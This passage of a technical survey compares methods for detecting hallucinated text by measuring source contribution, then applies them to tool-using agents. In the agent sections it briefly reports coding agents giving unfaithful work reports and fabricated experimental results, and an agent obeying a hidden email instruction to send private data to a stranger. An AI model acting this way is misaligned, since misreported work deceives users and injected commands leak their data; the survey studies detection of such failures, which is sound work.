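*MiniCheck* (2024) describes how to train such a verifier without collecting thousands of real errors. GPT-4 expands each fact in a claim into two sentences that support it only in combination, then writes a document containing both. A second document omits one of these sentences, so it no longer supports the claim. The verifier trains on the claim paired with each document and has to learn which details matter. The resulting 770-million-parameter model matched GPT-4's accuracy in the paper's tests at 1/400 of the cost.

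The table shows the AUC for finding unsupported sentences. The removal methods use the 14B scorer, and each verifier appears in its best version.

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood contrast | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| All removal measures, perplexity and length | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
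| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language-model judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The judge did best everywhere, and its lead over the contrast was largest on meeting summaries, at 0.18. MiniCheck came second on RAGTruth and TofuEval. The contrast was competitive only with the entailment model and with ContextCite, which also works by removing text but was not designed as a detector.

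Judges may have improved since the first tests on RAGTruth, where they did worse than detectors trained on labelled examples. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) finds that carefully prompted judges now often rival those detectors, and suggests that better language models are one reason. It also reports that every detector tested was less accurate on sources longer than 5,000 characters, with F1 falling by 0.09 to 0.23.

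Bouke's case for the contrast rests on cost, estimated in billions of arithmetic operations per sentence.

| Method | Operations per sentence (billions) | AUC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood contrast, 1.5B scorer | 429 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, reading the full source | 717 | 0.831 |
| All removal measures, perplexity and length, 14B scorer | 17,897 | 0.773 |
| Language-model judge | 20,376 | 0.853 |

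The contrast with the small 1.5B scorer uses about one forty-seventh as much compute as the judge. MiniCheck is a more relevant comparison because it is far more accurate than that contrast and uses only 1.7 times as much compute. The contrast's best AUC of 0.745 required the 14B scorer, which takes roughly ten times as many operations as the 1.5B scorer and several times as many as MiniCheck.

The contrast's remaining advantage is that it needs no specially trained verifier. That could matter for a language or technical field without a good verifier, provided the scorer can read the text. All three benchmarks are in English, so Bouke's results don't show how well the contrast would work in such cases.

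A signal that takes little compute could still be useful if it caught errors that a verifier missed. To test this, Bouke trained simple classifiers that combined each verifier's score with the six removal measures. The table shows the AUC on RAGTruth.

| Verifier | Alone | With removal measures |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.853 | 0.844 |
| MiniCheck, full source | 0.831 | 0.832 |
| MiniCheck, one passage at a time | 0.792 | 0.832 |
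| AlignScore, one passage at a time | 0.765 | 0.815 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.765 |
| Entailment model, one passage at a time | 0.721 | 0.793 |

Adding the removal measures improved the weaker methods but not the two strongest. With them, MiniCheck reading single passages did as well as MiniCheck reading the full source. This suggests the measures partly make up for what a verifier misses when it can't see all the evidence at once.

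The result for the judge is less conclusive because the method of combining scores was itself harmful. Adding only perplexity and length to the judge's score lowered its AUC to 0.798. With a better method, the removal measures might help. On TofuEval, adding them lowered the judge's AUC from 0.881 to 0.851, and on RAGBench they didn't significantly improve any verifier.

### A scorer that did not write the answer

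Bouke's scorers were reading other models' answers, so the contrast measured the text's dependence on the source for the scorer, not for the writer.

With this approach, a company can use the same scorer to check text from every online service, without access to the models behind them. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach by comparing the scorer's internal vectors for each answer token with and without the documents. It also subtracts the influence that reached a token through earlier words of the answer. A classifier trained on these differences found hallucinated tokens better than five other detectors on RAGTruth's question-answering portion and on HalluRAG. The classifier needs labelled examples, unlike the plain contrast.

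A separate scorer may also be better at detecting misuse of the source. In the summary that wrongly said Charlotte Dujardin would retire, the article had made the wording likely for the model that wrote it, so that model's own contrast would probably look normal. A scorer that interpreted the article correctly could give the statement a lower probability with the article than without it. Consistent with this, Bouke's combined classifier detected statements that contradicted the source (0.777) about as well as statements with no basis in it (0.770). But Bouke did not have any model score its own answers, so these results can't confirm the explanation.

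The choice of scorer also matters because a scorer that has already learned a fact relies less on the source. Vankov and colleagues chose a 1-billion-parameter model, partly because earlier research suggested that small models are more likely to follow the text they receive. In their test with three abstracts, the AUC fell from 0.88 with this model to 0.82 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Their other two tests showed no such decline, and on RAGTruth Bouke's largest scorer did slightly better than the smallest, so a small scorer is not always better.

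In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) calculated attribution scores for passages about cybersecurity, trained the model further on some of the source material, and calculated the scores again. For ContextCite, AttriBoT and a third method based on the answer's probability, the scores shifted downwards after the training, and the ranking of the passages changed considerably. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model has already learned its content.

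Scoring an answer with the model that wrote it doesn't solve this problem. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether removing the retrieved text can show where a model got a fact. They changed a value, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the model to answer. If it gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it gave the true one, it had answered from memory. Across six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory.

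They then had each model score its own answers and measured how well different methods identified those that came from memory.

| Method | Average AUC over six models |
|---|---|
| Contrast at the disputed value | 0.79 |
| ConSens | 0.70 |
| Contrast over the sentence | 0.67 |
| Largest leave-one-out drop | 0.61 |
| Entailment model | 0.51 |

ContextCite, which they ran on only one of the models, scored 0.51. Narrowing the contrast from a sentence to the disputed value helped, as narrowing it from an answer to a sentence had for Bouke. But getting the 0.79 requires knowing which value to check. When the method was applied to every number in an answer, its AUC for one model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

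The entailment model evidently overlooked the changed dates. The edited passages contained the false date, so they contradicted every answer that gave the true one, and a good verifier should have noticed. Abbas and colleagues conclude from the last row that verifiers can't detect answers from memory, because a model will cite a passage that agrees with what it has written. Their experiment doesn't support such a general conclusion, because the missed dates are a weakness of this entailment model.

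In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages in 220 cases, but it followed the edited passage in 191 of them. The contrast can show that a model could already produce a fact without the source, but the model may still take that fact from the source when given it. Among the 220 cases, the AUC of the contrast at the disputed value was only 0.65.

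## Can the idea be applied to agents that use tools?

Source contribution could plausibly help check what an agent reports after using a tool, but no published study appears to have tested it for this purpose. Researchers have mostly tried to detect faulty tool calls instead, with methods that don't measure contribution. The most promising of these methods tests whether the files and functions named in a call exist.

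### What counts as the source?

An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. It writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a search engine or a command line, reads the output, and continues until it can write a final report. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, write the history available to the agent at step t as

Hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

where o₀ is the initial input, such as the user's request, the later o's are tool outputs and other observations, and the a's are the model's own reasoning and tool calls.

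The appropriate source depends on what the agent is writing.

| What the agent writes | What it should rest on |
|---|---|
| The name of a tool and the form of its arguments | The tool descriptions |
| The values of the arguments | The request, earlier tool outputs and sometimes a default in the tool description |
| An action that assumes something, such as that a file exists | The state of the environment |
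| The final report | The tool outputs |

Unlike the other sources, the state of the environment isn't text in the prompt. The agent has information about it only from earlier observations, which may be incomplete or out of date. A contribution method therefore can't attribute any of the output to a folder that the agent never listed.

The agent's own reasoning is also hard to classify. The model wrote it, so it resembles the prefix of a translation, but it often repeats facts from a tool's output.

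### Invented calls, false assumptions and misstated results

An agent may call a tool that nobody registered or pass an argument that the tool's definition doesn't contain. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) deals with both errors. A program can reject such calls by comparing them with the list of tools.

Invented values are harder to catch because the tool call may look valid. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts a value as hallucinated if it is ungrounded, meaning the user never provided it explicitly or implicitly, even if it is a plausible or correct guess.

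A call can also rest on a false assumption about the environment. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, studied this problem in coding agents. In one case, an agent wrote a script containing the line "from dvc import DVC". The package dvc existed but contained nothing called DVC, so the script would have failed. They define the false assumptions of an action a in a state s as

H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false}

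where φ(a) is the set of conditions that the action takes for granted and ψ checks whether a condition holds. A call is hallucinated if this set contains anything.

Finally, the report may misstate what the tools returned. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of such errors, separates answers that contradict the tool's output (the tool returns the year 2022 and the answer says 2023) from answers that add unsupported claims or leave information out. An agent may also run a real test but claim more than the result supports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin with a simulated client. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung.

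### How common are these errors?

Shan and colleagues analysed 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix software bugs. They found at least one hallucinated tool call in 1,931 runs (43.9%). The rate was 46.6% for failed runs and 32.3% for successful ones. Failed runs made up four fifths of the sample, so the overall rate would be lower for an agent that usually succeeds. Wrong paths and missing files accounted for 43% of the hallucinated calls, and missing Python modules or names for another 42%.

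The rate looks much lower in *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *LiveMCPBench* tested models on 95 everyday tasks, such as collecting news and saving a summary as a PDF, with access to 527 tools. Of 814 tool calls by Claude Sonnet 4, 9% involved hallucination.

The two figures differ partly because 43.9% is a share of runs and 9% is a share of calls. Runs in the coding study averaged about 27 calls, and 9,595 of the 120,801 calls (7.9%) were hallucinated.

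The similarity between 7.9% and 9% doesn't mean much either, because the definitions differ. Shan and colleagues counted calls that couldn't work in the actual environment, so an agent that opened the right file and then invented its contents would not add to their count. Mo and colleagues give no precise definition, but their discussion covers fabricated tool outputs as well as hallucinated calls. Their 814 calls also seem to include searches for a suitable tool, because Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 5.59 tool executions and 2.98 searches per task, which together come to 814 over 95 tasks.

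Neither study shows how often final reports misstate tool outputs. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured this with 750 questions for which the tool returned a value that contradicted what a model might remember. Seventeen of the 19 models called the tool but ignored its result in 0.7% to 5.5% of cases. The other two, both from the older Llama 3.1 family, did so in 11% and 30%. No model added invented data in more than 2.4% of cases. Skipping the tool altogether was more common, at 12% to 29%.

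These were single questions, and reports on long projects may be much less reliable. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark of coding agents doing research found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. The paper also warns that such evidence comes almost entirely from expert review or a single language-model judge.

### Checking an action against the environment

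Shan and colleagues' detector, StateMirror, examines each action before the agent carries it out:

1. It converts the action into a standard form, including the code of any script that the action would run.
2. It extracts the action's assumptions, for example that a file exists or that a module contains a certain name.
3. It checks these assumptions in the agent's workspace without changing anything.
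4. If one is false, it returns a warning that describes the mismatch.

If StateMirror can't determine whether an assumption holds, it lets the action pass. In one example, an agent tried to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file with `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200`. The tool's second argument had to be a file name, and no file called "100" existed, so StateMirror flagged the call.

Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents. Annotators had labelled 1,401 of these as hallucinated, and StateMirror found 1,011 of them (72%). It wrongly flagged 64 of the other 1,107 (5.8%), often because the action itself or an earlier step would have created the missing file. Most of the misses came from assumptions that the program failed to extract.

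The researchers had selected all 2,508 actions for signs of failure, so the 5.8% is not a false positive rate for ordinary actions. A live test gives a better idea of that rate. StateMirror examined 3,829 actions and issued 50 warnings. Immediate failures confirmed 46 of them, so at most four were false alarms, or about 0.1% of the sound actions.

Language models did worse at judging the same 2,508 actions. Three models given a description of the repository found 45% to 54% of the hallucinated actions and flagged 17% to 39% of the sound ones. Each judgment typically took about 15 seconds, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror.

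In 79 runs with the model Qwen3.8, blocking the flagged actions reduced token use by 11.8% and time by 15.8%, but the agent solved 48 tasks either way. Agents can often recover from errors in such actions because the environment returns an error message, whereas a misstatement in a final report produces no such message.

StateMirror treats the environment as the source and measures support, not source contribution. If an agent correctly guesses a path it has never seen, StateMirror lets the action through, which is the right result here. A contribution measure would have trouble separating correct guesses from wrong ones, because neither draws on an observation.

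### Detectors that use the model's internals

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a small classifier, or *probe*, on the model's last-layer vectors. It receives three of them joined together:

z = [h(name), average of h(arguments), h(end)]

The probe takes one input from the start of the tool's name, a second averaged over the argument tokens, and a third from the closing bracket. It then estimates the probability that the call is hallucinated.

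The training labels came from comparing each call with a reference call in a public dataset. A call counted as hallucinated if the tool's name or the arguments differed after standardization, so even a sensible alternative would count as an error. The probe learns whatever distinguishes matching calls from the rest, so it doesn't measure how much the request or the tool descriptions contributed.

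For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe found 53% of the hallucinated calls and flagged 3% of the sound ones. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 7B, it found 61% and 62% of the hallucinated calls but flagged 18% and 24% of the sound ones. The results may also be optimistic, because the detailed results for two of the models cover 2,411 calls, the size of the whole dataset, even though Healy and colleagues set aside only 20% of the data for testing.

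A simpler method is to ask the model for the same call three times and check whether the answers agree. This found 79% of the hallucinated calls for GPT-OSS-20B and 73% for Llama, with almost no false alarms, but only about 45% for Qwen. Healy and colleagues report higher recall for their probe on all three models. However, the recall they list for the probe in that comparison is an average over hallucinated and sound calls. For hallucinated calls alone, the probe had higher recall only on Qwen. The probe's main advantage is that the model needs to generate the call only once.

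Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, used attention instead. The method treats the tokens as points in a network and the attention between two tokens as the strength of their link. It then calculates four properties of this network at every layer, using the mathematics of graphs. One of them, *smoothness*, indicates whether strongly linked tokens have similar vectors:

S = 1 − Tr(XᵀLX) / (λ‖X‖²)

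X contains the tokens' vectors, L is a matrix that describes the links, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of L. For example, in a network of two linked tokens whose vectors are single numbers, smoothness is 1 if both numbers are 1, and 0 if they are 1 and −1.

With Llama 3.1 8B, smoothness at one layer caught 213 of 217 hallucinated calls (98.2%), which Noël describes as near-perfect detection. But its precision was only 23.6%, so it must also have flagged about 690 of the 783 sound calls. Flagging all 1,000 calls would have given a precision of 21.7%. Its AUC was 0.541, barely better than guessing.

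Combinations of five features worked much better, with an AUC of 0.845 for Llama and 0.900 for Mistral 7B. They need no trained classifier, but setting the thresholds requires 50 to 100 labeled calls. Noël found that these thresholds don't carry over to other models or to very different tools.

This method doesn't measure source contribution either, because the spectral features describe the whole network of tokens without identifying which ones belong to the request or to a tool's output. The attention ratios used for retrieved documents at least separate attention on the source from attention on the answer.

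The table compares the detectors. The spectral false positive rates follow from the published recall and precision.

| Detector | Hallucinated calls found | Sound calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 3% |
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 18% |
| Probe, Qwen 7B | 62% | 24% |
| One spectral feature, Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 88% |
| Five spectral features, Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 23% |
| Five spectral features, Mistral 7B | 82% | 14% |
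| StateMirror, actions from failed runs | 72% | 6% |

The rows can't be ranked fairly because StateMirror was tested on a different kind of error and a different set of actions. A probe might detect that an agent chose the wrong tool for a request, while StateMirror would pass the call if everything in it existed.

### Where did the error begin?

An error early in an agent's run can spread through later steps that are otherwise sound. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could find the step where the error began, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. They collected 693 runs from seven agent systems, and 443 of the runs ended in a wrong answer.

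Of 13 models that read complete runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, identifying the responsible step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Errors in tool use, such as a missing call or a wrong argument, were the hardest to locate. The five proprietary models located 11.6% of them on average, and the best located 19.4%.

GPT-5's accuracy was also lower on longer runs, falling from 40.3% for runs of up to five steps to 23.9% for runs of 11 or more. Showing GPT-5 one step at a time raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7% but used more than three times as many tokens.

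Liu and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark difficult by removing every run on which four language models agreed about the error. Human annotators initially agreed on the responsible step in only 77.9% of cases. The low scores therefore don't show how models would do on typical runs, but they suggest that a judge that reads only the final report and the history may miss where an error began, especially if it began in a tool call.

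### Attribution in an agent's history

Qian and colleagues have come closest to applying source contribution to agents. Their method explains why an agent took a particular action, which can be a tool call or a final answer. It reveals the history to the model one component at a time and measures how much each addition raises the log-probability of the action a:

gᵢ = log p(a | C₁ … Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁ … Cᵢ₋₁)

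Here C₁, C₂ and so on are components such as the request, a piece of reasoning or a tool's output. The method then scores the sentences within the most influential components. A sentence ranks highly if removing it makes the action less likely, as in leave-one-out scoring, and if the action remains likely when the model receives only that sentence.

In one run, an agent read an email containing a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger, and it obeyed. The method scored the email highest, and within the email it scored the hidden instruction highest. In another run, an agent correctly answered two questions about a memo. The user's request scored highest and the memo second. A tool's output can evidently rank below the request even when the answer is fully grounded, because the request determines what the answer is about.

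Qian and colleagues tested the method on only eight runs, which they designed themselves. Its top-ranked sentence matched the annotators' choice in 94% of the components tested, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out scoring and ContextCite. They did not test whether low scores identify ungrounded outputs, so the detection and false positive rates are unknown.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) applied attribution to tool calls for another purpose, detecting attacks on an agent. It constructed pairs of tasks that differed only in where a required value came from. Evidence from the user's side dominated in 75.0% of cases when the user supplied the value, but in only 16.7% when the agent had to get it from a tool. This is encouraging because attribution usually identified the right source. However, it also means that a low contribution from the request is normal when the agent has to look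 something up, so a detector would need to know which source should supply each value.

### A misreported price

An invented example shows how likelihood contrast might work on an agent's final report. A user asks for the sale price of a kettle. The agent calls a price tool, which returns a list price of €59 and a sale price of €48, and then reports a sale price. The test would score only the reported price, once with the full history and once with the tool's output replaced by an empty result. It would flag the price if the contrast is small or negative. The table shows made-up probabilities for three possible reports.

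| Reported sale price | Probability with the tool's output | Probability without it | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| €48, which is correct | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| €45, an old price from the model's training | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.2 |
| €59, the list price | 0.60 | 0.02 | 3.4 |

The test catches the remembered price but passes the list price, because the model took that number from the tool and misinterpreted it. *AgentLTL* (2026) has a grounding rule that requires every entity in the final answer to appear in an earlier tool output, and it would give the same two results. A verifier that compared the report with the tool's output should catch both errors and would be easy to run on an output this short, so it is unclear what the contrast would add.

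The contrast can also flag a correct price if the model already knew it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that agents that work with images often did not need informative tool calls to answer correctly, so such cases may be common.

Legitimate defaults cause a similar problem in tool calls. Suppose the agent asks for the price in euros although the user never mentioned a currency. The request contributed little to that choice. If the tool description names euros as the default, counting the description as a source would prevent a false alarm. If it doesn't, the agent may have made a reasonable guess from the language of the request or used the most common currency in its training data. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* would accept the guess only if the user had implied the currency.

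The test is harder to apply when the agent's earlier steps repeat a fact from a tool's output. For example, the agent may note that "the sale price is €48" before writing its report. If the test then removes the tool's output but leaves the note, the price remains likely and the correct report looks ungrounded. Removing the note as well would fix this case, but in a long run the same fact may appear in many places.

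Qian and colleagues' approach of revealing one component at a time could help. Suppose that the probability of "48" rises from 0.05 to 0.85 when the tool's output is revealed, and then to 0.90 when the agent's note is revealed. The gains in log probability (using natural logs) are 2.8 and 0.06, so the method attributes the number mainly to the tool's output. If the note wrongly says €84, the probability of "84" might rise from 0.01 to 0.02 with the tool's output and then to 0.90 with the note, for gains of 0.7 and 3.8. A detector could treat the large gain from the note as a warning that the number came from the agent's own note.

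Computed values would trigger the same warning. If the user wants three kettles, the correct total is €144, a number that no tool returned and may first appear in the agent's reasoning. The *AgentLTL* rule would also reject it, unless the agent had used a calculator tool. But a wrong total of €134 could depend heavily on the tool's output, because the agent started from the right price and multiplied incorrectly. Repeating the calculation is a more reliable check than either method.

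Sometimes the agent lacks an observation it needs. If it never called the price tool, there is no output to remove, and the problem can be found by checking the log of tool calls. An incomplete output is harder to notice. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines the programs that turn a tool's internal result into text for the agent. The text may leave out how much the tool searched or whether it cut off a list. If a tool checks only ten shops and returns "lowest price: €48", an agent that reports €48 as the lowest price available is relying on its source and repeating it accurately. Both a contribution measure and a verifier would pass the report, even if a shop the tool didn't check sells the kettle for €40.

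## How often is sound text flagged, and why?

When set to catch 90% of fully detached hallucinations in the German–English dataset, ALTI+ wrongly flags about 2% of other translations. When set to catch 90% of all hallucinations, it flags about two thirds of the translations without hallucinations. Most of the rates available for retrieval-augmented answers fall between these two figures. If hallucinations are rare, even a 2% rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. Many false alarms involve sound text that didn't depend much on the source, such as a fact the model learned in training.

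### False alarms in translation

Dale and colleagues reported precision at 90% recall but not false positive rates, which can be calculated from the dataset's 323 hallucinations and 3,092 other translations. A detector with 90% recall catches 291 of the hallucinations. ALTI+ had a precision of 12.5% at that recall, so it must have flagged about 2,326 translations, of which 2,035 were false alarms. Its false positive rate is therefore 2,035/3,092, or 66%.

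The false-alarm rate for fully detached hallucinations is less certain because Dale and colleagues don't say how many there were. Guerreiro and colleagues counted 118 in the same data. Catching 106 of them at a precision of 67.4% means flagging about 158 translations, 51 of them wrongly, which is 1.6% of the translations outside those 118. Dale and colleagues counted 29 more hallucinations of all kinds than Guerreiro and colleagues did. If all 29 were fully detached, there would be 64 false alarms, a rate of about 2%.

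Some false alarms may still be useful to a reviewer, since 1,044 of the 3,092 other translations contain lesser errors. But Dale and colleagues found that ALTI+ scores for these translations were distributed much like its scores for correct ones, so it probably flags the two at similar rates.

### When hallucinations are rare

Fully detached hallucinations make up about 3.5% of this dataset and are much rarer in ordinary output. If π is the share of hallucinations, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

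precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose that 1 translation in 1,000 is fully detached and that the rates stay the same. Among a million translations, ALTI+ would catch 900 of the 1,000 hallucinations and raise about 15,600 false alarms. Its precision would be about 5%, and a reviewer would have to read 18 flagged translations to find one hallucination. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half the flags to be right.

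The table gives the same calculation for the other detectors, using the count of 118.

| Detector | Others flagged when catching 90% of all hallucinations | Others flagged when catching 90% of fully detached ones | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 58% | 7.2% | 1% |
| ALTI+ | 66% | 1.6% | 5% |
| COMET-QE | 57% | 50% | 0.2% |
| LaBSE | 27% | 1.4% | 6% |
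| XNLI | 30% | 2.1% | 4% |

Ordinary text may produce fewer false alarms than this, because the dataset contains only translations that other detection methods flagged as suspicious. But such translations don't necessarily have a low source share, so we don't know how much this selection affects ALTI+.

Guerreiro and colleagues set a threshold on sequence log-probability that flagged about 5,000 of their 1.3 million translations of ordinary text, or 0.4%. They examined 200 of the flagged translations in the dataset and found that 33% were correct. If that share held for all 5,000, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 0.13% of all translations. This estimate is rough because the dataset includes a disproportionate number of the worst-scoring translations. It is also unclear how many hallucinations such a strict threshold would miss.

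How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the system does with flagged text. Guerreiro and colleagues automatically replaced the 200 flagged translations with better-scoring alternatives, and almost all the correct ones stayed correct. Dale and colleagues applied a similar procedure to 150 correct translations. An automatic quality score fell slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, when ALTI+ chose the replacements, and rose from 0.27 to 0.39 when LaBSE chose them. A system that rewrites flagged translations can therefore tolerate many false alarms, though the rewriting takes some extra computation. False alarms do more harm if the system deletes flagged text, and Bouke warns that a detector used as a silent filter can suppress correct statements.

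### Rates for summaries and retrieved documents

Studies of summaries rarely report false positive rates. Onyshchuk and colleagues give balanced accuracy, which was about 57% for their attention detector. A detector could get that score by catching 20% of unfaithful summaries and flagging 5% of faithful ones, or by catching 90% and flagging 75%. Xie and colleagues report how well CoCo correlates with human ratings, and Jia and colleagues give correlations and balanced accuracy for FFLM. Bouke compares detectors by AUC. A user can't work out from any of these results how many sound sentences would be flagged.

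If the percentages Yan and colleagues report for clinical summaries refer to sentences, they imply that withholding the fifth of the output with the lowest attention scores removed about 43% of the unfaithful sentences and 6% of the faithful ones.

For retrieval-augmented answers, Yeh and colleagues published the precision and recall of several detectors at the threshold with the best F1. They also included a baseline that flagged every answer. Its precision is the share of answers that contain hallucinations, so we can calculate false positive rates. The table shows the results for RAGTruth. Each cell gives the share of hallucinated answers caught, then the share of sound answers flagged.

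| Model that wrote the answers | LUMINA | ReDeEP | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 77%, 31% | 75%, 34% | 79%, 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 78%, 19% | 72%, 18% | 82%, 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74%, 38% | 79%, 47% | 95%, 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 93%, 60% | 86%, 58% | 90%, 51% |

Few operators would choose these thresholds. When half the answers contain hallucinations, F1 favors detectors that flag many answers. For Llama 2 7B, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.669, not far below LUMINA's 0.740. A stricter threshold would lower both figures in each cell.

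The results also depend on the high share of hallucinations in RAGTruth. LUMINA's precision for Llama 2 13B was 78%. If only 5% of the answers contained hallucinations, precision at the same threshold would be about 18%.

False alarms were much rarer on HalluRAG, the smaller set of questions about Wikipedia articles. LUMINA flagged 5 of 59 sound answers by Llama 2 7B, none of 67 by Llama 2 13B and 1 of 69 by Mistral 7B. These samples are small, so even 0 out of 67 is compatible with a true rate of about 4%. Yeh and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same answers. They left out questions that the article couldn't answer, which are a known source of false alarms, as explained below.

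### Facts the model already knew

A correct answer can look ungrounded if the model could have given it without the source. With likelihood contrast, a word that has probability p₀ without the source can't have a contrast higher than −log p₀, because no probability can exceed 1. That limit is close to 0 when p₀ is close to 1.

Suppose a retrieved article states that the capital of France is Paris, and the scorer gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 without the article. The contrast is then at most 0.11, even if the article raises that probability to 1. An invented detail whose probability rises from 0.20 to 0.30 because it fits the article's topic has a contrast of 0.41. Any threshold that flags the invented detail therefore also flags "Paris".

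Bouke considers this the main reason for the weak results on RAGBench. No threshold can solve the problem, because a well-known fact scores low whether or not the source supports it.

It would help to know when a model had already seen a document in training, since a system could then give less weight to a low score. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for signs of this inside nine language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used 250 Wikipedia passages, half of which they took to be part of the models' training data. For each passage, they ran the model with and without the passage as context and compared its internal vectors at the last token. The difference at layer l is reduced to a single number:

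sₗ = ⟨hₗ(with) − hₗ(without), vₗ⟩

Here hₗ is the vector and vₗ is the direction in which these differences vary most across passages. This produces 10 to 23 numbers per passage, depending on the model. A simple classifier uses them, with some measures of how the output changed, to predict whether the passage was in the training data. Leaving out the output measures made almost no difference.

The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, with an average of 0.84. Scores based on the probability the model assigned to the passage's text had AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.60. For three of the models, Yu and colleagues replaced the unseen passages with ones closer in topic to the seen passages. The AUC changed by less than 0.06, so differences in topic explain little of the result.

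Differences in date could explain more of it. The "seen" passages come from copies of Wikipedia made before March 2017, and the "unseen" ones date from after February 2018. The models came out in 2024, so they may have been trained on many of the later passages too. The classifier could then have learned to tell older text from newer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify which passages were in the training data.

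On MIMIR, another collection, the method did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues say this is because the seen and unseen passages in MIMIR come from different kinds of sources. That is hard to accept, because such a difference should make the two groups easier to tell apart, and the method did well (0.84 to 0.97) on a collection of book passages that Yu and colleagues also describe as split by domain.

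Even a reliable version of the method wouldn't show where a particular answer came from. A model can know a document and still take the answer from the copy in its prompt, as Abbas and colleagues found in most of their tests with altered dates. Yu and colleagues state that their method can't determine whether an individual output came from context or memory. It also can't establish that a model is safe when no difference appears, or that exposure in training caused a difference that does appear. At best, the method could indicate that a document's contribution score is hard to interpret.

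### Poor documents and correct refusals

Search systems sometimes return documents that don't answer the question. The right response is then to say so, but a sentence such as "The documents don't give the opening date" takes few of its words from the documents. Yeh and colleagues found that such answers often had a low document score and a high stored-knowledge score, a combination LUMINA treats as a sign of hallucination.

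GPT-5 classified the causes of 50 false alarms on RAGTruth. It attributed 24% to poor documents, 32% to wrong labels and 44% to other causes. Many of the cases with other causes involved tasks that require more reasoning, where the two scores tended to be close.

Some of the false alarms blamed on poor documents may have been correct flags. Yeh and colleagues mention cases in which the model added details and examples from its own knowledge when the document was vague. If the document doesn't support those details, they are ungrounded even if they are true.

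### Repeated and scattered support

Methods that remove one passage at a time can flag a sentence because more than one passage supports it, such as when two passages give a museum's opening year. Search results often repeat each other, so this should be common.

Bouke notes that support scattered over several passages can have the same effect. The study split every source into five chunks of whole sentences, regardless of where each piece of evidence began or ended. Bouke suggests splitting sources at the boundaries between pieces of evidence. That would help with scattered support but not with repetition, where removing all the passages at once is safer.

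### Short and unusual inputs

The HalOmi study by Dale and colleagues shows how detectors can go wrong on very short texts. The Spanish translation of "Kemet.", an ancient name for Egypt, correctly kept the word unchanged, but its average log-probability was −2.76, the lowest of the 11 published examples. The exclamation ":Oh" was translated as "¿Por qué no lo haces?" ("Why don't you do it?"), a complete hallucination with a higher log-probability of −2.18. Any log-probability threshold that catches the hallucination would also flag "Kemet."

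Source contribution ranks this pair correctly, with a score of 0.69 for "Kemet." and 0.37 for the hallucination. In another example, the model translated ":::Jeez." as "Dios mío." ("My God"). Dale and colleagues list this as a false alarm, probably because the slang word has many possible meanings. Its ALTI+ score of 0.58 is ordinary for a correct translation, but its scores on the other measures were more unusual. Its ALTI-T score, for example, was only 0.36, which suggested an omission.

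The translation of "Bye," as "Hasta luego, amigo.", which adds the word "friend", has the same ALTI+ score as "Dios mío.", so any threshold that catches this small addition would flag both. Dale and colleagues point out that very short sentences are unusual in NLLB's training data and that the model often gives their translations low confidence, even when they are correct. They suggest adding more short sentences to the training data. Until then, a detector tuned on full sentences may raise many false alarms on chat messages or menu labels.

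### Words that follow from the prefix

Some words depend little on the source because the text before them makes them likely, such as the surname "Khan" after "Sadiq" in one summary. For the same reason, the last token of a word usually has a lower source share than the word's other tokens.

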